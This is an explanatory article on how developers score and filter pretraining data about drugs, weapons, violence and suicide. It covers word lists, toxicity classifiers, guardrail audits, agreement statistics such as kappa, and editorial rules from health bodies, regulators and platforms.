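# Scoring training documents for responsible treatment of drugs, violence, weapons and other dangerous subjects

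## What does it mean to score a document for its treatment of a dangerous subject?

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model learns from during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model predicts what comes next in the text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights when the prediction is wrong. Much of the text comes from the public web, so it includes a good deal about drugs, weapons and violence. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before pretraining, developers remove duplicates, try to reduce harmful content, and sometimes take out examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

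Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so developers score it with a program that gives each document a number or a label, and they use that score to decide what to do with the document. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as a list of banned words. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such rules as transparent and needing little computing power, but limited to a document's surface. Judging how a document treats its subject takes a method closer to reading. Developers commonly have a large language model rate a sample of documents against a rubric (a set of written criteria), then train a much smaller model on those ratings and run it on the rest. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

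The small model makes it practical to score large collections. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which rates text for educational value, used 32 graphics processors to score about 322 million documents in roughly 72 hours. It split each document into 512-token chunks and averaged their scores. Averaging is reasonable for educational value but much less so for danger, because one page of weapon-building instructions would barely change the average for a long, otherwise harmless book. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) instead took the highest score of any chunk when it ran an existing toxicity scorer over long web pages.

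### What developers do with a score

The bluntest use of a score is to remove documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that removes "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data from a new language model's training corpus. The model's developers plan to add detection for specific harms later.

Developers can also remove parts of a document instead of the whole. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens to make models worse at medicine, a stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to suppress. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, and it did less damage to the models' other abilities. So removing text by subject does leave a model knowing less about that subject. That is a good result if the discarded text was all recipes for poison,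 but not if it also included poison-control leaflets.

A developer who does not want to remove a document can show it to the model less often. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* distinguishes selection, which means choosing which documents to keep, from reweighting, which means choosing how much of each domain the model sees. Reweighting acts on groups of documents, but a developer could treat all documents with a middling safety score as a group. Developers can also increase weights. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, draws on Dolma 3, a corpus in which upsampling for quality repeats documents two to seven times.

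Documents can also be rewritten. To improve the prose of web pages, *Recycling the Web* (2025) prompts a large model to work out each page's purpose and write a better version, then scores the results and keeps only the top 10%. Maini and colleagues apply the same idea to unsafe documents in a method called recontextualisation, where a model rewrites the text to explain the harm while keeping the information.

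Maini and colleagues also insert a marker into harmful passages and leave them in the corpus, so that the model learns to associate such text with the marker. When the trained model generates text, software can steer it away from continuations that make the marker likely.

The harm from a wrong score depends on how the score is used. If a filter removes a good health leaflet, the model never trains on it, and if a developer down-weights the leaflet, the model trains on it less. A needless rewrite wastes computing power and may introduce errors. A mistaken tag may teach the model to treat ordinary medical advice as suspect.

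### Four properties under one label

A developer who marks a document "unsafe" may mean any of four things. Subject matter is what the document is about. Framing is how the document treats its subject, for example by explaining, reporting, criticising, warning or promoting. Endorsement means presenting a harmful act or view as good, admirable or worth doing. Operational detail is information specific enough to help a reader carry out the act.

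Framing and endorsement need separate columns, even though they overlap because promoting something means endorsing it. A newspaper report can quote a dealer's boast without endorsing it, and a writer can recount what he did in a neutral, factual tone while making clear that he would do it again. Vocabulary alone doesn't show how a document treats its subject, since a text can discuss a slur without being toxic, as *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes.

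Five invented documents about methamphetamine will serve as examples. A news report covers a police raid on a home laboratory and quotes the arrested man, who is proud of his product. A history describes how armies issued the drug to soldiers in the Second World War and what it did to them. A clinic's leaflet advises people who already use the drug on clean equipment and the signs of an overdose. This is harm reduction, information meant to make a risky practice less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. A memoir recalls two years of heavy use as the best of the author's life. A production guide sets out ingredients, equipment and steps in the flat tone of an appliance manual.

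| Document | Subject matter | Framing | Endorsement | Operational detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Methamphetamine | Reporting | None (quotes a boast) | Very little |
| History | Methamphetamine | Explaining | None | Very little |
| Harm-reduction leaflet | Methamphetamine | Warning and advising | None; takes use as given | Some, on using with less danger; none on making |
| Admiring memoir | Methamphetamine | Promoting | Strong | Very little |
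| Production guide | Methamphetamine | Explaining | None stated | Full, on making |

All five documents have the same subject label, shown in the second column. A developer who filters on that label must either keep the production guide or lose the history.

Scoring by endorsement works somewhat better. It picks out the memoir but leaves the production guide in the same class as the news report, because a recipe need not praise anything. Treating publication of a recipe as endorsement doesn't solve this, because a pamphlet that condemned the drug on every page and printed the full method would then count as endorsing it, and endorsement would no longer be distinct from detail. Framing alone has a similar problem. It doesn't separate the history from the guide, since both explain.

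When documents are scored on both endorsement and operational detail, only the news report and the history still look alike, and few developers would want to treat those two differently. The leaflet is harder to score because its detail helps a reader both to take an illegal drug and to survive taking it. Whether such detail counts against a document depends on which act the rubric's writers consider harmful, and they have to decide that before any rater begins.

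The distinctions matter because the documents need different remedies. Removing the admiration from the memoir could make it a useful account of addiction. Recontextualisation does little for the production guide, because the information itself is dangerous and a faithful rewrite would keep it. If both documents get the same score, the developer can't use that score to decide which to rewrite and which to discard.

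Existing schemes only partly solve this problem. Mendu and colleagues object to two-way labels because these confuse harmful intent with discussion of a harm. They separate Topical text, which discusses a harm, from Toxic text, which promotes it or helps to cause it. This would keep the history from being classed as harmful but would still put the memoir and the guide in the same class. Maini and colleagues use a single safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe).

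Keeping several scores per document is practical, at least for qualities other than the treatment of dangerous subjects. *Edu-QuRating* scored each document on three dimensions of quality as well as on educational level, and kept only the 16% of documents that were above the median on all three quality dimensions. That share would have been 12.5% if the three scores were unrelated and 50% if they were identical, so they overlapped rather little, and merging them would have lost information. Scores for framing and endorsement would probably overlap more, since most promotional text endorses what it promotes.

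### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a developer decides that the memoir and the production guide are harmful and the other three are fine. (Someone might reasonably dispute the memoir.) Two measures borrowed from document search describe how well a filter does against that decision. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook page on search engines, defines precision as the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant. For a safety filter, precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

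F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. Three crude filters for the five documents come out like this:

| Filter flags a document for | Documents flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | All five | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
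| Endorsement | Memoir | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Any practical detail | Leaflet, production guide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The endorsement filter has the best F1 but lets the production guide into the corpus. F1 doesn't account for how bad each document is, so a developer with a strong view about which kind of mistake is worse should look at precision and recall separately. Maini and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed harmful text, so they ran two classifiers and used the higher score.

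Harmful documents are rare in a real corpus, so high precision is hard to achieve. If 1,000 of a million documents are severely harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 900 harmful documents and 19,980 harmless ones, for a precision of about 4%.

The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more, which the researchers treated as harmful. In an audit, a second annotation of 975 documents from the classifier's severe category confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms included domain-registration lookups, source code and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle chemicals safely. The researchers kept the flagged documents in their corpus and generated a reflection to go with each, so these errors did less damage than they would for a developer who deletes flagged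 documents.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Precision and recall are measured against an answer key made by raters, who may be people or models. If two careful raters read the same memoir and disagree about whether it endorses drug use, the filter's F1 score against either rater's key is less meaningful than it seems. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, that the plain percentage of matching labels can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who both answer "no" nearly every time will usually agree, regardless of what they read.

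Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies to two raters who label the same items:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction as agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance that perfectly matched raters would reach. Here is an invented case in which two raters decide whether each of 100 documents about drugs endorses drug use:

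| | Rater B: endorses | Rater B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: endorses | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rater A: does not | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The raters agree on 6 + 84 = 90 documents, so observed agreement is 0.90. Rater A answers "endorses" 10% of the time and Rater B 12% of the time. If each answered at random at those rates, they would both say "endorses" on 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of the documents and both say "does not" on 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.804, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters are about halfway between the two. Kappa is this low despite 90% agreement because the raters agreed on only 6 of the 16 documents that at least one of them thought endorsed drug use.

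The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if both raters had split their labels evenly between the two answers. Some statisticians think kappa is too low when a category is rare, and James describes alternatives that are more stable when the labels are unbalanced. Verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are widely used, but James notes that researchers do not all accept the cut-offs. Agreement may be low because the instructions are vague, the raters need more training, or people differ on the question. Raters can also agree and be wrong. If two raters both mark every document about methamphetamine as an endorsement, and correctly pass every document about gardening, their kappa will be 1.

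Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes a related measure called alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, such as a safety score from 0 to 5, alpha can weight disagreements by distance, so that scores of 0 and 5 for the same document lower it more than scores of 4 and 5.

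## What goes wrong when a filter looks only at words and topics?

The easiest way to keep harmful text out of a corpus is to look for words that often appear in such text. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*, most toxicity filters for pretraining data use a page's web address, a list of banned words or a trained classifier. Word lists and early classifiers are weak because they depend on vocabulary, which is much the same whether a writer is warning about a harm or promoting it.

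### Word lists and the C4 corpus

The best-known word list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which made it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admitted that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures. This test is sensible for a search box, because a user who doesn't see a suggestion can still type the word.

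The developers of T5, a Google language model, then used the list for a very different purpose, to filter web pages for a training dataset. They built the dataset, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that they removed any page that contained any word on the list. A single match is enough, whatever the word means in context. "Sex" is on the list, so a sex-education page can fail because of its title. A suicide-prevention page can fail because it quotes one obscene message that a bullied teenager received.

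Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the word list to see what it had removed. The corpus had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. Part of that gap probably comes from the rule itself, because a long page, such as a thorough guide or report, has more chances to contain a listed word.

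The researchers then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Although the list consists mainly of sexual terms, only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The other 69% of documents were not necessarily harmless, since the list also contains slurs and a cluster about politics may include abuse.

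The list also affected some groups more than others. It was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Using a model that predicts a text's dialect, they estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. They recommended against using such lists to build web corpora.

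*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites the removal of legal and medical pages as a reason to filter adult material by web address alone. Its filter uses a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, instead excluded every document containing a listed word. The list includes "pleuritis", the medical term for inflammation of the membrane around the lungs, presumably because a related word is a Dutch curse. It also includes "zak", an ordinary word for a bag that can be used as an insult. The developers acknowledged such ambiguities but accepted them for wide coverage, since they were giving an existing model further training rather than starting from scratch.

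Word lists can also flag harmless phrases. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied two lists to Common Crawl text that mentioned named people. "Slave" and "married to" were among the five most frequent matches for one of them, HateBase, a list of hate-speech terms. A filter that treats "slave" as a sign of hatred will wrongly flag most histories of slavery.

### Classifiers trained on online comments

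A toxicity classifier uses labeled examples instead of the fixed list. People label many texts as toxic or not, and the classifier learns which words and phrases go with the toxic label. It then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold.

*Dolma* (2024) describes an open pretraining corpus and two classifiers trained for it, one to detect hate and one to detect "not safe for work" material. Both use fastText, a small, fast program that relies mainly on the words in a text and little on how sentences fit together, and were trained on examples from the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a similar classifier, trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to detect obscene language, threats, insults and identity-based hate speech.

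Those categories suit comment sections, where the usual problem is one person abusing another, but they are a poor match for web pages about dangerous subjects. Because "kill yourself" is a common insult, a classifier may learn to treat similar phrases as toxic, even though writers of suicide-prevention pages need those phrases to reach the people they want to help. The methamphetamine production guide described earlier would probably pass because it contains no threats or insults.

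*Dolma* removed single sentences, a gentler rule than C4's removal of whole pages. A prevention page would survive, though perhaps without the sentence that names the warning signs. In tests of two thresholds, the filters removed 5.5–7.3% of the text at 0.4 and 29.1–34.9% at 0.0004. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on tests of general ability, but *Dolma* used 0.4 to keep enough tokens, so the amount of toxic text left in the corpus depended partly on how large the corpus had to be.

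Different filters also remove different text. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) compared three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. The detectors flagged similar shares of pages, between 4.02% and 6.38%, but each found clear hate speech that the others missed. The highest figure came from a word list that required at least three matches per page to limit false alarms. With a one-match threshold, the list would have flagged 17.78% of pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check, another toxicity classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that *Dolma*'s fastText classifier had flagged.

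Word lists can also miss a lot. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxic language in several corpora with a classifier and a taxonomy of toxic terms. The classifier flagged at least 1% of documents in every corpus, while the taxonomy flagged as few as 0.01%.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared these older filters with newer systems and with human judgment. They extracted sentences that mentioned a gender or a regional origin from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and another 257,210 from the same documents passed every filter.

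The four filters were the Shutterstock list, HateBase, *Dolma*'s classifier and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abusive content. The researchers also ran three guardrail models, which classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe while an AI system is in use. These were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which was released with the safety test SALAD-Bench. All three are language models of similar size, and each has its own list of harms. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, which the researchers counted as unsafe in their main analysis.

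The closest pair of guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard agreed with either of them only about half as well:

| Kappa | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 0.249 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Llama Guard | – | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| MD-Judge | 0.340 | – | 0.604 |

Surprisingly, in the first row, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both agreed more closely with a word list made for autocomplete than with Llama Guard. This suggests that replacing a word list with a language model won't by itself produce judgments about framing. It doesn't prove that the guardrails only match words, because a model that understood every sentence would still flag a lot of sexual material that the list also catches. Llama Guard's low agreement may come from its list of harms, which Stranisci and colleagues trace to Meta's usage policy and describe as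 heavily weighted toward intellectual property and privacy.

#### What two human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students then annotated 500 of the sentences, deciding for each whether they would remove the document. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. If their judgments are treated as correct, the filters' precision on this sample was 11.5% and the guardrails' was 8.7%.

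Those figures are too low to use as estimates for a whole corpus. The researchers oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are probably harder cases than sentences that every system flags. The annotators also disagreed on 15% of the sentences (kappa 0.46), so the keep rates depend on how one counts split votes. Stranisci and colleagues say that two annotators are enough to show the direction of the disagreement but not how such judgments vary across cultures. Guardrails are also designed to decide whether a chatbot should accept a prompt or give an answer, and a sentence that a chatbot shouldn't write can still be fine for a model to learn from.

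The annotators marked 76 sentences for keeping because they contained practical information. *Dolma*'s classifier flagged one of these, a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial. The annotators marked 35 others for removal as soft invitations to risky behaviour. An advertisement can promote a drug without using rude words, and the 35 included sales copy for cannabis gummies that passed all four filters.

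Some of the annotators' decisions are hard to reconcile. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they turned sex workers into commodities, and 22 for keeping because they made sex workers visible. The second group included an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", which would fit easily in the first. Part of the difficulty is that the annotators, like the guardrails, judged each sentence without the surrounding text, which often shows whether a writer is quoting an advertisement, criticising it or publishing it.

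#### Which harms the filters missed

Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged sentences mostly for intellectual property (34.7%) and privacy (33.9%), with weapons third at 6.7%. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent illegal acts (24.0%) and politically sensitive topics (22.8%). None of the four filters targets these categories. MD-Judge mostly flagged toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the filters target. It flagged 2,948 such sentences that had passed all four filters.

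Not all of these are harms that the filters missed. The same audit found that people would keep most of what guardrails flag, and one of the "unsafe" sentences was a partisan complaint about immigration that an annotator wanted to keep as a political view. A safer conclusion is that filters built around sex and insults cannot detect a privacy violation or weapons instructions in polite language.

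#### Who gets flagged

The audit mainly measured how often the systems flag mentions of different groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard's rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. All three guardrails and the Shutterstock list also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But these rates come only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't show what share of all writing about a group a filter would remove.

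They also don't distinguish bias in the filter from bias in the web. In their earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "pornographic actor" was the occupation that filters removed most often for Western women. If pages about women are more often pornographic, even an accurate pornography filter will remove more of them. Both kinds of bias leave fewer women in the corpus, but they need different remedies.

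The audit did not select sentences about drugs or weapons, so its percentages can't be applied to those subjects. The mechanism probably still applies, because a drug's name appears in both clinical leaflets and sales copy.

### Why developers still use crude filters

Developers use word filters mainly because they need little computing power. *Dolma* reports that its reimplementation of C4's filtering rules took 122 processor-hours per terabyte of text, and estimates that one cloud machine with 192 virtual processors could filter all 200 terabytes of its raw data in five days. This filtering needs no graphics processors, unlike the educational-quality scoring described earlier. Even the blog post *Negative words can be harmful*, which criticizes the Shutterstock list, grants that word lists are convenient and easy to scale to trillions of tokens.

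Word lists are also easy to inspect. Anyone who reads *Fietje*'s list can find "pleuritis" and delete it, and Dodge and colleagues could measure the damage to C4 because its developers had named their list and published their rule. *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that commercial classifiers such as Google's Perspective API are more accurate than word rules, but outsiders can't reproduce their results. Outsiders can inspect a word filter only if its developers publish it, however. After surveying 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier concluded that most developers don't release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering, and that recent reports describe it only in general terms.

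A word list does less damage if a developer uses it to choose pages for a slower, more careful rater instead of removing them outright. Checking a health leaflet that contains the word "sex" would take some extra computing time, but the leaflet wouldn't be discarded for that word alone. This approach would recover many of the pages C4 lost. It would still miss the methamphetamine production guide, because a page with no listed words would never reach the second rater.

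## What can the rules of newsrooms, health bodies, encyclopedias and law supply to a rubric?

A developer who wants raters to judge framing has to define good framing. Editors, health bodies and regulators have already done much of this work, because they have long had to decide how to present suicide, drugs, violence and terrorism. A rubric can reuse a rule if a rater can check it by reading the document. Many rules can't be checked this way because they depend on the writer's intent or on where the story ran.

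### Health guidance on suicide

The most detailed rules concern suicide. *Preventing suicide* (2023), a World Health Organization (WHO) guide for journalists, lists six things to do and eight to avoid. The rule against describing the method is the most useful for a rubric. It covers the nature, quantity or combination of drugs, how the person obtained them, and any brand name. If an editor decides to mention the method anyway, WHO advises doing so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. A rater could therefore use three levels: no method, a method named in general terms, and a method described closely enough to copy.

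WHO also tells journalists not to sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems. These are different faults, since an article can make suicide seem an ordinary response to debt without praising it. A criterion might ask whether the document, in its own voice, presents the act as admirable, ordinary or a solution. That wording would excuse a report that quotes someone else's admiration, but WHO is stricter and advises against reporting the details of suicide notes at all, since even a quoted note can romanticise a death.

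Other rules call for content such as accurate facts, information on where to get help, or an account of someone who got through a crisis. The safety score of Maini and colleagues does not measure these. Its best value is 0, for safe, so a neutral page about suicide and a page that might help someone would get the same score. A developer who wanted to repeat the helpful page more often in training would need a second, positive score.

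The advice on wording makes a poor criterion. WHO prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide", which implies a crime, and rejects "successful suicide". The US National Institute on Drug Abuse similarly recommends "person with a substance use disorder" over "addict". This advice is reasonable for someone writing today, but older books and newspapers almost always use the older terms. A rater who took off points for those terms would largely be measuring when a document was written, and would also be bringing back the banned-word list.

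### Does the way journalists report a death change what readers do?

The rules on suicide rest on much more research than most editorial advice does. WHO counts more than 100 studies of media reporting and suicide, mainly from high-income countries. In a 1974 study, Phillips compared months in which a suicide made the front page in the United States with months in which none did. There were 33 front-page months in 20 years, and suicides rose in 26 of them. If the stories had no effect, rises and falls should have been about equally common.

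Later studies measured the effect. WHO reports that across the better ones, suicide rates rose by an average of 13% in the one to two months after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and deaths by the reported method rose by about 30%. The results varied a lot between cases. The increase usually peaked within three days and levelled off after about two weeks.

A celebrity's death may distress people however journalists report it, so the 13% rise may not all be due to bad reporting. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, acknowledges in a note reproduced by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, that causality is always difficult to prove. The larger rise in suicides by the reported method is stronger evidence that reporting matters, because grief alone wouldn't lead people to choose the same method. In Austria, suicides after one celebrity's death also rose more in regions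 where the largest newspaper had more readers. Neither finding shows how much detail a report must include to cause harm.

Vienna comes closer to a test because the reporting there changed. In the 1980s, suicide-prevention experts persuaded journalists to follow guidelines when covering suicides on the city's underground railway. Coverage became less sensational, and WHO reports that suicides on the underground fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate by 20%. *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* (Sorensen, Lien and colleagues, 2022) gives the fall in railway suicides as 84%. Either figure is large, but this was a before-and-after comparison in one city, and other things may have changed at the same time.

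Stories of coping seem to help, although the effects are smaller. WHO cites eight randomised trials that found benefits from material about constructive coping and suicide prevention, and a pooled analysis that found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Trials like these rule out many other explanations, but fewer suicidal thoughts may not mean fewer deaths. The evidence on deaths comes from a hip-hop song by Logic whose title is the number of the US suicide lifeline. During 34 days of heavy public attention to the song, the lifeline received over 9,000 more calls (6.9%) than earlier trends predicted, and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%).

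These findings are some reason to weight the rules unequally. The rule against detailing methods is the best supported. The rule against glamorising has some support, because the largest increases followed sensational or glamorised reports about entertainers, though the effect of glamour is hard to separate from that of fame. WHO prefers "died by suicide" mainly because it avoids stigma. None of these studies measured whether an admiring article about methamphetamine leads anyone to take it, so applying the rules to drugs or weapons relies on analogy.

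### Violence, crime and the naming of killers

Broadcasting rules cover more subjects. Rule 2.4 of Ofcom's *Section two* forbids programmes to condone or glamorise violent, dangerous or seriously antisocial behaviour if people are likely to imitate it as a result. A rater can judge from the text whether a passage condones or glamorises the behaviour, but the likelihood of imitation is a prediction about an audience, and two raters who read the passage the same way could still disagree about it. A rubric should score only whether the passage condones or glamorises the behaviour, or at least record the likelihood of imitation separately.

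The BBFC, which sets age ratings for films in Britain, considers both how much detail a film shows and whether it presents harmful behaviour approvingly. It looks at how closely the film shows the techniques of crime and violence, and whether it glamorises knives and other weapons that are easy to get. It is also likely to rate a film more strictly if it shows bullying or other antisocial behaviour uncritically. On drugs, the BBFC aims to protect children and vulnerable adults from material that may encourage misuse. It will cut or reject a work that, "taken as a whole", actively promotes illegal behaviour.

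A program that scores a document in short chunks has difficulty judging the whole work. A novel about a drug dealer may dwell on his money and cars before his life falls apart, and most of its chunks would look like promotion. Using the highest chunk score for the whole document, as Mendu and colleagues did with an existing toxicity scorer, would give the novel a bad score because of those chunks. That rule suits operational instructions, which are just as usable wherever they appear, but a rater judging endorsement needs to see the ending.

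*Reporting on suicide*, guidance from Britain's main press regulator, IPSO, says that newspapers must avoid excessive detail, and that what counts as excessive depends on the circumstances. In its 2023 key points, IPSO asks for particular care with novel methods, because a report can draw attention to a method that few people knew about. Novelty may matter for training too. Removing one of thousands of pages that describe something will hardly affect what a model learns, but removing the only source for a dangerous technique could make a real difference. A rater can't tell from the page alone whether it is the only source, so someone would have to search the rest of the corpus.

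For coverage of mass killings, WHO refers journalists to recommendations from Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, an American charity, which include giving perpetrators less attention so that fewer people identify with them. WHO acknowledges that there is less research on imitation of mass killings than of suicide. It would be better for a rubric to take off points for dwelling on the killer's image, grievances or fame than for naming the killer. Penalising names would mark down most histories and court reports, including those that don't dwell on any of these things.

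### What an encyclopedia adds

As an encyclopedia, Wikipedia has to cover subjects that a newspaper may leave alone. Under its policies, editors should represent the significant published views on a subject fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. Articles should not read like instruction manuals, and editors should not remove material solely because some readers find it objectionable.

The rule against manuals is especially useful because it separates knowledge about a thing from directions for doing it. An article on nerve agents can explain how they affect the body, who has used them and which treaties ban them. It doesn't need quantities, temperatures or an order of steps. A rater could look for those three features and for sentences that address the reader as someone about to do the work. Such sentences are only a sign of a manual, since a technical paper can give a complete method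 in the past tense without addressing the reader.

Neutrality is harder to score. A neutral article on a massacre reports the death toll and the courts' findings without calling the killers evil. If a rubric gives points for criticism, this article will score below an angry blog post that contains less information. A criterion that requires only the absence of endorsement avoids this problem.

### Exceptions in platform rules and European law

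Rules for online platforms are closer to what a rubric needs, because they cover how reviewers should treat material that seems to break a rule but may have a legitimate purpose. YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. Its reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule and, if it does, whether it contains enough context to stay up. Naidu reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (2025) that in December 2025 the company added public-interest material, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches, to the exceptions in several policies.

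YouTube describes three kinds of context that can earn an exception:

- Basic facts, such as who appears, when and where the events took place, and why the video shows them.
- Condemnation, opposing views or satire.
- Discouragement of imitation, with an explanation of the harm. The words "Don't try this at home" may not be enough on their own.

All three work as questions for a rater, and the last helps keep disclaimers from raising a document's score. A guide to making a drug might open with "for educational purposes only", but that line gets no credit if the rubric gives credit only for an explanation of the harm.

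For the riskiest subjects, including hate speech, suicide and graphic violence, YouTube also requires the context to be in the video or audio itself, because viewers may never see the description. The same rule makes sense for text, but if software cuts a long page into chunks before training or scoring, a condemnation in the first paragraph may end up in a different chunk from the extremist speech it condemns. A rater who sees the whole page will then credit context that is missing from the chunk the model trains on.

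Some material may be unacceptable in any context. YouTube's list of such material includes instructions for suicide or self-harm, for building a bomb meant to injure people and for manufacturing a firearm, as well as unmodified copies of videos made by terrorist groups. So an exception for good framing stops applying above a certain level of detail.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which requires hosting companies to remove terrorist content on an authority's order, has a similar structure. Its definition covers five kinds of material:

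1. Material that incites terrorist offences by advocating them, including by glorifying terrorist acts, and so creates a danger that someone will commit one.
2. Material that solicits people to commit or contribute to an offence.
3. Material that solicits people to take part in a terrorist group's activities.
4. Instruction on making or using weapons or hazardous substances, or on other techniques, for the purpose of a terrorist offence.
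5. Threats to commit an offence.

The law lists glorification and instruction separately, so a flatly worded bomb manual and a poem praising a bomber can both qualify, for different reasons. A rubric needs the same distinction between endorsement and operational detail to score the methamphetamine memoir and the production guide.

Article 1(3) exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also protects polemic or controversial views in public debate. Whoever assesses the material must determine the "true purpose" of its publication. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, says a 2017 directive on terrorism has a similar provision. In 2021, EUbusiness carried statements from critics who argued that the exemption would be meaningless without real safeguards and judicial control.

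An official can ask who posted the material, look at the rest of the account and hear an appeal, but a rater of training data usually has only the text. Propagandists can imitate the style of a news agency, so a rubric can replace "true purpose" with the purpose the text would serve for a reader. The regulation tells officials to consider a statement's wording and context, and both are at least partly visible on the page.

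### Turning the rules into a score

Researchers have already turned the rules for reporting on suicide into scoring instruments. Sorensen and colleagues built one, TEMPOS, from the American recommendations, in a northern California county that had seen clusters of youth suicides. A rater scores each of its ten items 2 for full adherence, 1 for partial adherence or 0 for none, using a written definition of each level for that item. The researchers chose three levels because a yes-or-no item would treat a passing mention of a method the same as a graphic description. The total score is the percentage of available points earned, excluding items that don't apply.

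Four raters tried a draft of the scale on five articles, and the researchers rewrote definitions that had caused confusion. Five outside experts then reviewed the scale, and the researchers tested it on ten more articles. They then applied it to 220 American articles from June 2018, when the fashion designer Kate Spade and the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain died within three days of each other. The first author rated every article, and one of five other raters independently scored each one.

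| TEMPOS item | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Details about the suicide note | 97.3% | 0.975 |
| Details about the method or scene | 91.8% | 0.941 |
| Visual content | 92.3% | 0.832 |
| Prevention and mental health resources | 80.9% | 0.743 |
| Non-stigmatising language | 83.1% | 0.587 |
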